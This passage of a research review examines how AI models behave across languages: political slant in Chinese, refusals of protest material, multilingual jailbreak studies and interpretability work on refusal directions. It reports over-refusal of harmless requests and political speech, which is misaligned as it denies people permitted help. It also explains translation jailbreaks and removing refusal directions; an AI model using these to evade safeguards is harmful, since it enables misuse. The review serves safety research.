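But a model could take a different position on Chinese politics in Chinese and still have the same character, just as two people with the same values can disagree about a government if they have read different newspapers all their lives. If models were more deferential to authority in general when answering in Chinese, they should also favor other governments more. Waight and colleagues found little sign of this. The models they tested showed no clear tendency to favor the British or American governments in Chinese. Across the 37 countries, the link with press freedom likewise held only for questions about the country itself, not about the United States or China. Several models did describe Russia and North Korea more favorably in Chinese, which may reflect a broader political outlook or just what Chinese state media writes about those countries.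 Uneven training can explain all of this if it includes differences in what the text contains as well as how much of it there is.

Deliberate post-training fits the uneven-training explanation better, at least for the Chinese models. These models refused in both languages but more often in Chinese, as we would expect if developers set the same limits in every language but trained them more thoroughly in Chinese, the language regulators check. This would explain why DeepSeek was reluctant to advise Piper's Chinese-speaking protester. Post-training could also unintentionally widen the gap in American models. If developers mostly correct political answers in English, the slant from pretraining would remain in Chinese. Alice is a different case, because a company that wants propaganda in Russian and silence in English may have deliberately trained two behaviors, or may have used filters, which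 would not be evidence of the model's character.

A model with a single character can still answer differently in different languages because it guesses differently about its user. As with the question about unemployment insurance, a political question in Chinese may get an answer suited to someone in China. Models do sometimes apply the laws of countries the user isn't in. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, sent ten models requests from Australia for material criticizing governments and their leaders (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of those about freer countries.

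In a *Fortune* article about Chinese censorship and American models, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Osmonbekov also reports that in nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's refusals about Thailand and Cambodia, its written reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch. The Board varied the country in the request but not the language, so its results don't show that a prompt in Thai has the same effect as the name of the Thai king. If it does, a second explanation for the sixth study by Waight and colleagues is that models might describe governments more favorably in the languages of unfree countries because they respond as if the user lives under those governments' laws.

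Guessing where the user lives can't explain the Llama 2 result, because the questions were in Chinese both before and after the extra training and only the training text changed. For commercial models, researchers could test this explanation by asking the same question in Chinese while stating that the user lives in Toronto. If the answer then matches the English one, the model was guessing where the user lived. If it stays the same, researchers could compare an open model's answers before and after post-training to see at which stage the gap between the languages appears.

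## Do models refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages?

Every major developer trains its models to refuse help with bombs, fraud or malware, so if a model refuses such a request in English and fulfills it in Zulu, its developer almost certainly didn't intend the difference. Researchers look for these failures by sending a model the same harmful requests in several languages and counting the harmful answers. The reported rates have fallen substantially since 2023, although some of the drop comes from a misreading of the early results.

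### The first results

In 2023, machine-translating a harmful request was often enough to get GPT-4 to answer it. Yong, Menghini and Bach (*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, 2023) translated 520 harmful English requests into twelve languages, then translated the model's answers back into English to label them. GPT-4 fulfilled fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scottish Gaelic. In eight languages with more training data, including Italian and Bengali, it fulfilled between 0.6% and 13%.

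The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of harmful requests that GPT-4 fulfilled in at least one of four languages: Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. It doesn't describe any single language, although someone trying to misuse a model can try several. If GPT-4's failures in the four languages had been independent, the combined rate would have been 84%.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, instead had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages, three at each resource level. The researchers sent these to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 twice, first on their own and then with an English jailbreak instruction, which is meant to override the model's limits. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

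| | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, translation alone | 0.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4, translation alone | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| GPT-3.5, with the instruction | 72.1 | 81.9 | 81.5 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4, with the instruction | 28.3 | 40.2 | 37.1 | 44.8 |

When the researchers only translated the requests, harmful answers were more common in languages with less training data, as expected if uneven training is the cause. Some languages didn't fit this pattern. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 28% of requests in Bengali and 8% in Swahili, both low-resource languages, and to 18% in Thai, a medium-resource one. Once the researchers added the instruction, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers about equally often at all three resource levels, and nearly as often in English.

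Later work has sometimes confused the two conditions. With the instruction, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83% of the Swahili requests and 72% of the English ones, so using Swahili raised the rate by only 11 percentage points.

### Plain translation in newer models

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) presents the 83% figure as the result of translation alone, contrasts it with its own much lower rates, and concludes that translation has become far less effective as a jailbreak. Marx and Dunaiski sent requests from the same collection to seven newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. The right comparison for Swahili is GPT-3.5's 8%, so DeepSeek did worse in that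 language than a model from 2023.

The study is also too small to show that language no longer matters. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the 47 requests that stayed closest to the original English after being machine-translated and then translated back. DeepSeek's 17.4% is therefore about eight answers, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. Choosing requests that translate well probably also removed many that a model would have misunderstood.

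Every model gave harmful answers least often in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). If language had no effect, chance would still produce differences at least this large about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an effect. When Marx and Dunaiski tested longer conversations, models still often gave harmful answers, including in English.

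A larger test with newer models shows that translating a harmful request, with no other change, still makes some of them more likely to answer it. For *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), native speakers corrected machine translations of 100 harmful requests into seven African languages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests in English, 11% in Swahili and 58% in Yorùbá. DeepSeek 3.2 went from 0% in English to 8% in Swahili and 30% in Yorùbá. Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model, gave harmful answers to 2% in English, 1% in Swahili and 7% in Yorùbá. With 100 requests, chance could easily explain the difference between 2% and 7% for Opus, but not the difference between 2% and 58% for Haiku.

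### Refused, harmful or deflected

A model can respond to a harmful request without either refusing or helping. GPT-4 sometimes responded to harmful requests in Hmong by naming the language or translating the text into English. It also mistook a request for a computer script for a request for the script of a play. Yong and colleagues classified about two thirds of its answers in Hmong and Guarani as neither refusals nor real help.

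Akinode and colleagues call such an answer a deflection and count it separately. Their rates combine the 100 translated requests with two further sets, one adapted to African settings and one of 343 new requests written for such settings. They had filtered out new requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused, so the combined rates are higher than for ordinary harmful requests. The table gives percentages for English, then the average for six African languages (all but Xhosa).

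| Model | Harmful: English / African | Refused: English / African | Deflected: English / African |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40 / 38 | 56 / 18 | 4 / 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 / 9 | 91 / 83 | 4 / 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 / 33 | 81 / 43 | 5 / 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 / 11 | 83 / 63 | 7 / 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 / 8 | 81 / 80 | 8 / 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 / 2 | 76 / 54 | 22 / 44 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11 / 19 | 83 / 61 | 6 / 20 |

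Across all the models in the study, the average share of harmful answers barely changed, from 16% in English to 17% in the African languages. Refusals fell from 78% to 63%, and deflections rose from 6% to 20%. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers about as often in the African languages as in English, but it refused much less because it often failed to address the request at all. Counting only its harmful answers would miss this change, while counting only its refusals would wrongly suggest that its safety training had largely stopped working.

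Weak comprehension can look like safety because a model has to understand a harmful request to fulfill it. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{understands}) \times P(\text{complies} \mid \text{understands})$$

Suppose a model understands 90% of harmful requests in one language and complies with 20% of those. In a second language, it understands 30% and complies with 60% of those. It gives harmful answers to 18% of requests in both languages, even though in the second it is three times as likely to comply with a request it understands.

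Native speakers labeled answers from five models to 50 harmful requests in each of six languages. They found 29% of the answers harmful in Swahili and 22% in Igbo. The Igbo rate was lower because the models deflected 51% of requests in Igbo, compared with 9% in Swahili. Among the answers that addressed the request, 32% were harmful in Swahili, 45% in Igbo and 59% in Amharic.

This calculation treats every deflection as a failure to understand, but that can't be true of all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of requests even in English, which it should have understood easily. Those deflections may have been a softer way of declining. The requests that a model understands in Igbo may also differ from those it misunderstands, so the 45% is only a rough guide to how it would behave if its Igbo improved.

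Better comprehension can make a model more harmful. On the newly written Amharic requests, xAI's Grok 4.3 deflected less often than Grok 3 (27% versus 50%) but gave more harmful answers (18% versus 13%). Akinode and colleagues suggest that the newer model understood more requests and fulfilled some of them. Amharic had the highest deflection rate in the human ratings, at 63%, although it has more training data than several of the other languages. The researchers suspect the high rate comes from its script, Ge'ez, which models split into many more tokens than the Latin alphabet.

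The subject of a request can matter more than its language. In English, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 3% of the original requests and 23% of those adapted to African settings. Claude Opus 4.8 fulfilled 20% of the newly written requests in English, more than in any of the African languages. The adapted requests are not exact equivalents of the originals, so their local references may not be the only cause of the higher rate. Still, a test that only translates requests written for American users can miss many of the failures African users would encounter, whichever language they write in.

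### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would refuse every harmful request, so researchers also measure how often models refuse harmless ones. Akinode and colleagues used 100 harmless requests on the same themes as the harmful ones, translated in the same way. The table covers only the directly translated sets. For each language, it gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests refused.

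| Model | English: harmful / harmless | Swahili: harmful / harmless | Yorùbá: harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99 / 72 | 100 / 68 | 79 / 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 / 46 | 92 / 43 | 85 / 32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 / 41 | 83 / 28 | 20 / 15 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86 / 52 | 92 / 46 | 76 / 41 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 100 / 48 | 88 / 48 | 53 / 35 |

The models refused many harmless requests in every language, but generally no more often in Swahili or Yorùbá than in English. A model can sometimes refuse more in another language, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to score any topics in Hindi. The difference was again clearer in deflections. Haiku deflected 12% of the harmless requests in English and an average of 39% in the six African languages, while Opus 4.8's rate rose from 16% to 28%. Models have little reason to deflect a harmless request, so this increase suggests they had trouble with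 the languages themselves.

Comparing refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests helps distinguish a more permissive model from a confused one. A permissive model that understood the requests would refuse fewer of both kinds, but it should still refuse far more of the harmful ones. In English, Haiku refused 98% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. In Yorùbá it refused 20% and 15%, so it hardly distinguished between them. That looks more like a failure to recognize harm than laxer values, which fits the uneven-training explanation. Opus 4.8 refused somewhat less in Yorùbá than in English but still distinguished clearly between harmful and harmless requests.

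The refusal rates for harmless requests are surprisingly high, even in English. This is probably partly because the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones, so a model that reacts to alarming words will refuse both. Labeling errors may also contribute, since a language model assigned the labels and people checked only those for harmful requests.

### Who counts the harmful answers

Most of these studies produce thousands of answers in languages the researchers can't read, so the researchers translate the answers into English before labeling them, use a second language model (the judge) to label them, or do both. Either step can create a false difference between languages or hide a real one.

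*TukaBench* used GPT-4.1 to label the models' answers. Its label matched the majority label of three native speakers for 80% of answers in Swahili, 61% in Yorùbá and 57% in Amharic. Guessing among the three labels would match about a third of the time. Average agreement over six languages was 65% with GPT-4.1 and only slightly higher with Gemini 3.5 (70%) or Claude Opus 5 (68%). GPT-4.1 was least reliable as a judge in some of the languages in which the models deflected most.

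For example, suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests in both English and Igbo, but deflects 5% in English and 50% in Igbo. If the judge mistakes one deflection in five for a harmful answer, it will report 6% harmful answers in English and 15% in Igbo. The apparent gap in safety would come entirely from the judge. A judge that mistakes harmful answers for deflections would instead make the weaker language look safe.

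GPT-4.1 may have made the second mistake. The native speakers labeled 26% of GPT-5.2's answers in the African languages harmful, while GPT-4.1 labeled no more than 17% harmful in any language on any of the three sets of requests. The speakers saw only 50 requests per language, and these may have been harder than average, so the difference doesn't directly measure GPT-4.1's error. But it does mean that the low rates for the best models could be underestimates.

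Back-translation can make an answer look more or less harmful than it is. Translation software often turns garbled text into fluent English, so loosely connected phrases can look like a plan. It can also lose the one technical term that made an answer dangerous. In a pilot test, Deng and colleagues found that human reviewers agreed closely with GPT-4's labels, with an agreement score of 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But both the reviewers and GPT-4 read English versions produced by Google Translate, so the check could not reveal translation errors. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, found in preliminary tests that their judge was more accurate when it read the original answers.

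### What Anthropic reports

Developers run similar tests before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. *Section 8*, the appendix to an online summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between the languages. It refused 0.06% of harmless requests, with rates near zero in every language. Claude Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to slightly more of the harmful requests, 99.27%, and refused 0.71% of harmless ones. Most of the gap between the two models came from requests about illegal drugs.

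All seven languages are high- or medium-resource, so while the results are good evidence that Anthropic's training carries over to Hindi and Korean, they can't show whether it carries over to Yorùbá or Igbo. A "harmless response" also isn't necessarily a refusal, because deflections are usually harmless too. The share of harmless requests refused is far below the 46% that *TukaBench* reports for Claude Opus 4.8 in English. The two figures come from different models, and requests that closely resemble harmful ones are harder to classify, so neither figure measures how often ordinary users get unwarranted refusals.

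More recent system cards describe small changes in both directions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had high rates of harmless responses and some of the lowest refusal rates on harmless requests of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. It also notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

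An overall refusal rate can hide a much lower rate in one language. If a test gives equal weight to seven languages, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests in six of them and 80% in the seventh scores 96% overall. Harmful requests in the seventh language would get a harmful answer or a deflection twenty times as often as those in the other six.

### Small open models and commercial ones

The widest gaps between languages are in small open models, whose parameters anyone can download. In a November 2025 study, Atil and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests to six models in ten languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to plain requests in six of the languages. Arabic and Korean are medium-resource, and Bengali, Swahili and Telugu are low-resource.

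| Model | English | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 13.5 | 24.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 19.0 | 42.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |

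The two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, gave harmful answers to at most 8% of requests in every language. All four open models gave harmful answers far more often in Telugu than in English, and Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 6% in English to 54% in Bengali. On a second set of 520 requests, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 never exceeded 2% in any language, while each of the open models exceeded 35% in at least one.

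Differences in comprehension can complicate the comparison. In Swahili, Qwen2.5 14B gave more than twice as many harmful answers as the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, although it gave fewer in the other five languages. The smaller model may have given fewer harmful answers in Swahili because it understood less of the language. The published rates can't confirm this because Atil and colleagues left out incoherent and irrelevant answers. They also had not yet found a native speaker to check the judge's Swahili labels.

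An open model can refuse harmful requests more reliably than a commercial one. The open Qwen 3.5 27B gave harmful answers to 5% of the combined *TukaBench* requests in English and 8% in the African languages, fewer than the commercial Haiku 4.5 in both. Size and recent training seem to matter more than whether a model is open. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and their smaller versions have less capacity to learn dozens of languages well. These models' failures follow the amount of training data in each language fairly closely, which fits the explanation that uneven training causes them.

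A commercial chatbot's refusal may also come from a filter outside the model, as with Yandex's Alice. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Anthropic runs Fable 5.1 with additional safeguards, including classifiers that block risky exchanges about subjects such as cybersecurity. Researchers can avoid this problem by running open models without filters, and anyone can examine those models' activations.

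## What happens inside a model when it fails to refuse in a low-resource language?

When an open model answers a harmful request in Khmer that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, note that these two failures look the same from the outside but need different fixes. A model that misses the harm has to learn more about Khmer, while one that detects it only has to act on what it already represents.

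A model that fails to recognize harm is making an error, as the uneven-training reading predicts. It is harder to interpret a model that recognizes the harm and answers anyway. The signal of harm could be too faint to trigger a refusal, or the model could be playing a Khmer-speaking assistant that doesn't object to helping. Researchers can partly separate these cases by strengthening the signal. Refusals should return if the signal was only too faint, but a model playing an assistant that doesn't object should keep helping.

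### Scores and thresholds

To measure how strongly a model registers harm in a single request, researchers scale the harmfulness direction $d$, the difference between mean activations for harmful and harmless requests, to a length of 1:

$$v = \frac{d}{|d|}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

The harmfulness score $s(x)$ of a request $x$ is the projection of its activation $h(x)$ onto the direction, which is how far along the direction the activation lies.

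Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and harmful English requests averaged (4, 5) while harmless ones averaged (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). The average scores are 6.4 for harmful requests and 1.4 for harmless ones. Suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 4. If harmful requests in Khmer average (2, 2) and harmless ones (0, 1), their average scores are 2.8 and 0.8. As long as individual requests stay close to these averages, every harmful Khmer request scores higher than every harmless one but below 4, so the model refuses none of the harmful requests. Lowering the threshold to 2 for Khmer would make the model refuse the harmful requests and still answer the harmless ones. If both groups' scores averaged 1.5, no threshold would separate them.

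Researchers summarize the separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. In the Khmer example, the AUC is 1 even though the refusal rate is 0. Real models don't apply a strict cutoff to a single number, but a high AUC with a low refusal rate would still indicate that the model has information about harm that it isn't using.

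### A direction shared by many languages

Experiments in English first suggested that a single direction in a model's activations could control refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that adding this direction made a model refuse even harmless requests.

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this direction also works in other languages. They translated English requests into 13 languages with Google Translate and called the collection PolyRefuse. The refusal directions they computed for different languages were roughly parallel, and a direction from one language also worked in others. Adding the English, German or Thai direction reduced compliance with harmful requests to almost zero in most languages.

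We would expect this if a model applies one set of limits in every language. The exception was Yorùbá, the only low-resource language of the 14. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B still complied with 28% of harmful requests in Yorùbá, about half its usual rate.

If the languages share a direction, something else must explain why models refuse less in some of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured separation with silhouette scores, which compare each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. Scores run from −1 to 1, and higher scores mean better separation. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with, then the silhouette score.

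| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 / 0.50 | 3.5 / 0.22 | 11.9 / 0.23 | 10.0 / 0.24 | 82.9 / 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 / 0.39 | 13.5 / 0.24 | 14.9 / 0.20 | 21.0 / 0.21 | 74.0 / 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 / 0.31 | 1.4 / 0.29 | 3.1 / 0.28 | 4.5 / 0.28 | 56.6 / 0.23 |

All three models separated harmful from harmless requests best in English, but the separation scores don't explain the differences in compliance among the other languages. Llama separated the two groups better in Yorùbá than in German, yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yorùbá and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful requests in Yorùbá form a compact group, which raises the score even though the two groups lie close together. The positions of individual requests are better evidence. The harmful requests that the models answered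 lay between the ones they refused and the harmless ones, as if the models had only partly detected the harm.

Wang and colleagues' choice of data also limits what the parallel directions can show. Before computing a direction for a language, they dropped the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse, judging by its probabilities for the first word of the answer. The directions therefore show that refusal works in much the same way across languages when it succeeds, but not what happens when it fails.

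### Harm that the model registers but doesn't refuse

To study the failures themselves, Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, six of them low-resource (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yorùbá), and tested the same three models. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused and, in the last column, the percentage of harmless requests refused.

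| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Low-resource, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

The researchers then computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score the requests in all the others. Harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them, including some in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, as in the invented Khmer example. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, though it had to be added more strongly in low-resource languages.

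Aziz and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the activations to decide whether a request was harmful, and used a few examples from each low-resource language to set its threshold. One or two harmful and one or two harmless examples often made it clearly more accurate. Computing a new direction from so few examples usually worked less well than reusing the old direction. Gemma's classifier, with its threshold set on one low-resource language, did almost as well on the others, with an average accuracy score (F1) of 0.908, compared with 0.912 in its own language. Llama's classifier transferred less well, at 0.628 compared with 0.804.

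The researchers added the direction when the classifier judged a request harmful and removed it when the classifier judged a request harmless. With 32 examples of each kind per language, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests in the low-resource languages, up from 43.9%. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 9.9% to 12.7%. The models' parameters did not change, so most of the information needed for the extra refusals must already have been in the activations.

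The remaining failures differed between models. In Gemma, 93.7% of them were requests that the classifier had wrongly judged harmless. In Qwen, 67.8% were requests that the classifier had correctly judged harmful but that Qwen still didn't refuse after the researchers added the direction. Llama's failures were split about evenly between these two types. The most extreme results were Qwen's in Amharic, where the classifier correctly identified 83.6% of harmful requests, but Qwen failed to refuse 52.1% of all harmful requests even with the direction added.

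The paper's title calls low-resource failures "action failures", which is too simple because the lower scores mean that the representation of harm is also weaker, though not missing. Together, the familiar direction, the lower scores and the refusals that return when the signal is stronger favor uneven training over a separate, indifferent character. Such a character could in principle explain Qwen's remaining failures, but a more ordinary explanation is that Qwen can't write the language well enough to refuse in it. The judge that labeled the answers counted garbled text as a failure to refuse. In a separate study, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), native speakers who read Qwen2.5's Amharic answers reported severe corruption of the script.

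### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiments by Wang and colleagues with three more low-resource languages, because Yorùbá was the only clearly low-resource language in the original PolyRefuse. The additions were Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia; and Tajik, a close relative of Persian. Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yorùbá, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These figures include useless answers.

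In Belarusian, the model's refusal direction was closely aligned with the English one, and adding the English direction reduced compliance to 1%. In Bashkir and Tajik, where the model had hardly ever refused, adding the English direction reduced compliance to 41% and 43%, a large drop that still left many failures.

The shared direction had less effect on refusals when Ivanova computed it from Bashkir or Tajik requests than from English ones. She tested each direction by removing it and measuring how many refusals disappeared. Removing the English direction eliminated nearly all refusals in English and Belarusian. Removing the Bashkir direction eliminated only 1% of English refusals and about 25% of Belarusian ones, while removing the Tajik direction eliminated 30% and about 63%. Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably affects refusals in any language,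 but her Belarusian results suggest that this is too strong for Tajik.

Ivanova's results suggest that the model had barely learned to refuse in Bashkir or Tajik, rather than that it had learned a different set of limits. The several-characters reading predicts different directions in different languages, and the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01 at the layer Ivanova used. But a Bashkir character with its own limits should also have a direction that controls refusals in Bashkir. When Ivanova removed the Bashkir direction, the model refused 28% of harmful requests in Bashkir, up from 12%. The Tajik direction had no effect on refusals in Tajik.

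The method may also have made the directions look more different than they are. Ivanova used layer 30 for every language, but the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. The procedure keeps only harmful requests that the model is inclined to refuse, and there may have been few of those in a language where it refused 8% of harmful requests. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least sure of the Bashkir ones.

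Tajik's script may be part of the problem. Speakers of Tajik and Persian can largely understand each other, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Persian the Arabic one, so a model splits them into different tokens. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, the smaller Qwen2.5 7B refused 67% of harmful requests in Persian. The two studies used different judges, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 67% in Persian and 8% in Tajik. What the model learned from Persian text apparently did little to help it refuse in Tajik.

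### Why the studies disagree

Wang and colleagues found poor separation between harmful and harmless requests, while Aziz and colleagues found good separation in the same three models with many of the same requests. Both findings can be right because they rely on different measures. A silhouette score uses the distance between whole activations, which also reflect a request's topic, length and wording. The AUC considers only the position along the harmfulness direction, so it can be high even when the two groups overlap in most other respects.

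Oppong and colleagues report a sharper conflict. They used translations into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili that native speakers had corrected. For each language, they computed the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, then measured how much of the English refusal direction that difference contained. It was less than 10% in most combinations of model and language. Swahili in Llama was the exception at 27%, with a cosine similarity to English of 0.46 and a difference about 59% as long as the English one. In Qwen2.5, the cosine similarity between Swahili and English was −0.02.

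The AUC can be high even when the cosine similarity is low. Suppose harmful and harmless requests in Swahili differ on average by 1 unit along the English direction and by 10 units perpendicular to it. The cosine similarity is then only about 0.1. But if scores along the English direction have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group, a harmful request outscores a harmless one about 99% of the time.

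This can't explain the negative values, such as −0.15 for Amharic in Llama, because they mean that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. Those must come from other differences between the studies. Aziz and colleagues computed their direction from ten languages combined and chose the layer where it most affected refusals in each model, which was layer 10 for Llama. Oppong and colleagues used only English and reported their main results for layer 16 in every model. A direction based on ten languages is less likely to include peculiarities of English. The requests also differed, and Oppong and colleagues warn that models split Amharic into many fragments, which probably distorts the geometry. They didn't intervene on the activations, so they can't tell whether the weak English signal caused the failures.

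The harmless requests in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions from the Alpaca data set, so a model could tell them from the harmful ones by a single familiar word, such as the name of a drug or weapon. A high AUC might then show that the model detected an alarming subject without understanding the request. This is plausible for small models. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) had models answer harmful requests with the help of a web page. On average, four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave a smaller share of harmful answers when the researchers translated the requests from English. The drop was mainly in requests that the models failed to understand, and most of the harmless answers that the researchers audited in lower-resource languages weren't usable.

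Restoring refusals doesn't prove that a model recognized the harm either. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, strengthened the English direction in four models and got many more refusals in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. In the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most of these "refusals" were statements that the model didn't understand the language. One of these smaller models also began refusing nearly every harmless request. Llama 3.1 70B mostly named the harm when it refused, which is better evidence of recognition, although only one person labeled the answers. Strengthening the English direction made all the models refuse less in Arabic, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding of a shared direction.

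Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between models. Gemma refused far more often in low-resource languages than Llama or Qwen did, and most of its remaining failures were errors by the researchers' classifier. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) broke down the activations of the same three model families into narrow features, some related to harm and others to the language of the text. In the later layers of Llama and Qwen, the two kinds pointed in similar directions, so a change of language could easily disturb the signal of harm. In Gemma they remained largely separate. None of the eight languages in the study was low-resource, so this separation is only a possible explanation for Gemma's better results in Khmer or Swahili.

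### From recognizing harm to refusing

So far, "harmfulness direction" and "refusal direction" have meant nearly the same thing, because researchers compute both from harmful and harmless requests. In English, models refuse most of the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones, so the resulting direction could represent harmfulness, the coming refusal or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found that models represent the two separately. Activations at the last word of the request mainly reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the full prompt, after a few formatting tokens, reflected whether the model would refuse.

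To test the difference between the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues gave models harmless requests and asked whether these could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A model can therefore refuse without judging a request to be harmful. The direction that Aziz and colleagues added might partly be a refusal direction, in which case adding it could make even an indifferent character refuse. The return of refusals is therefore weaker evidence that the model recognized the harm.

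In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) measured the two separately in Sarvam-30B, an Indian model for English and the major Indian languages. They paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one, so that an alarming subject was less likely to reveal which request was harmful. In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the English one. But the difference between harmful and harmless requests had a length of 37.4 in English and only 22 to 25 in the other languages. A similar direction with a weaker signal is what we would expect from uneven training across languages.

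The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost unrelated to the harmfulness direction, with absolute cosine similarities of at most 0.10. This change was largest in the last layers, where processing also became more specific to each language. Sarvam-30B passes each token through a few of its 128 "experts", small networks within the model. In the middle of the model, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. By the last layer, the overlap was zero to two, roughly what chance would produce. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) also identifies individual neurons that support refusals in both English and other languages.

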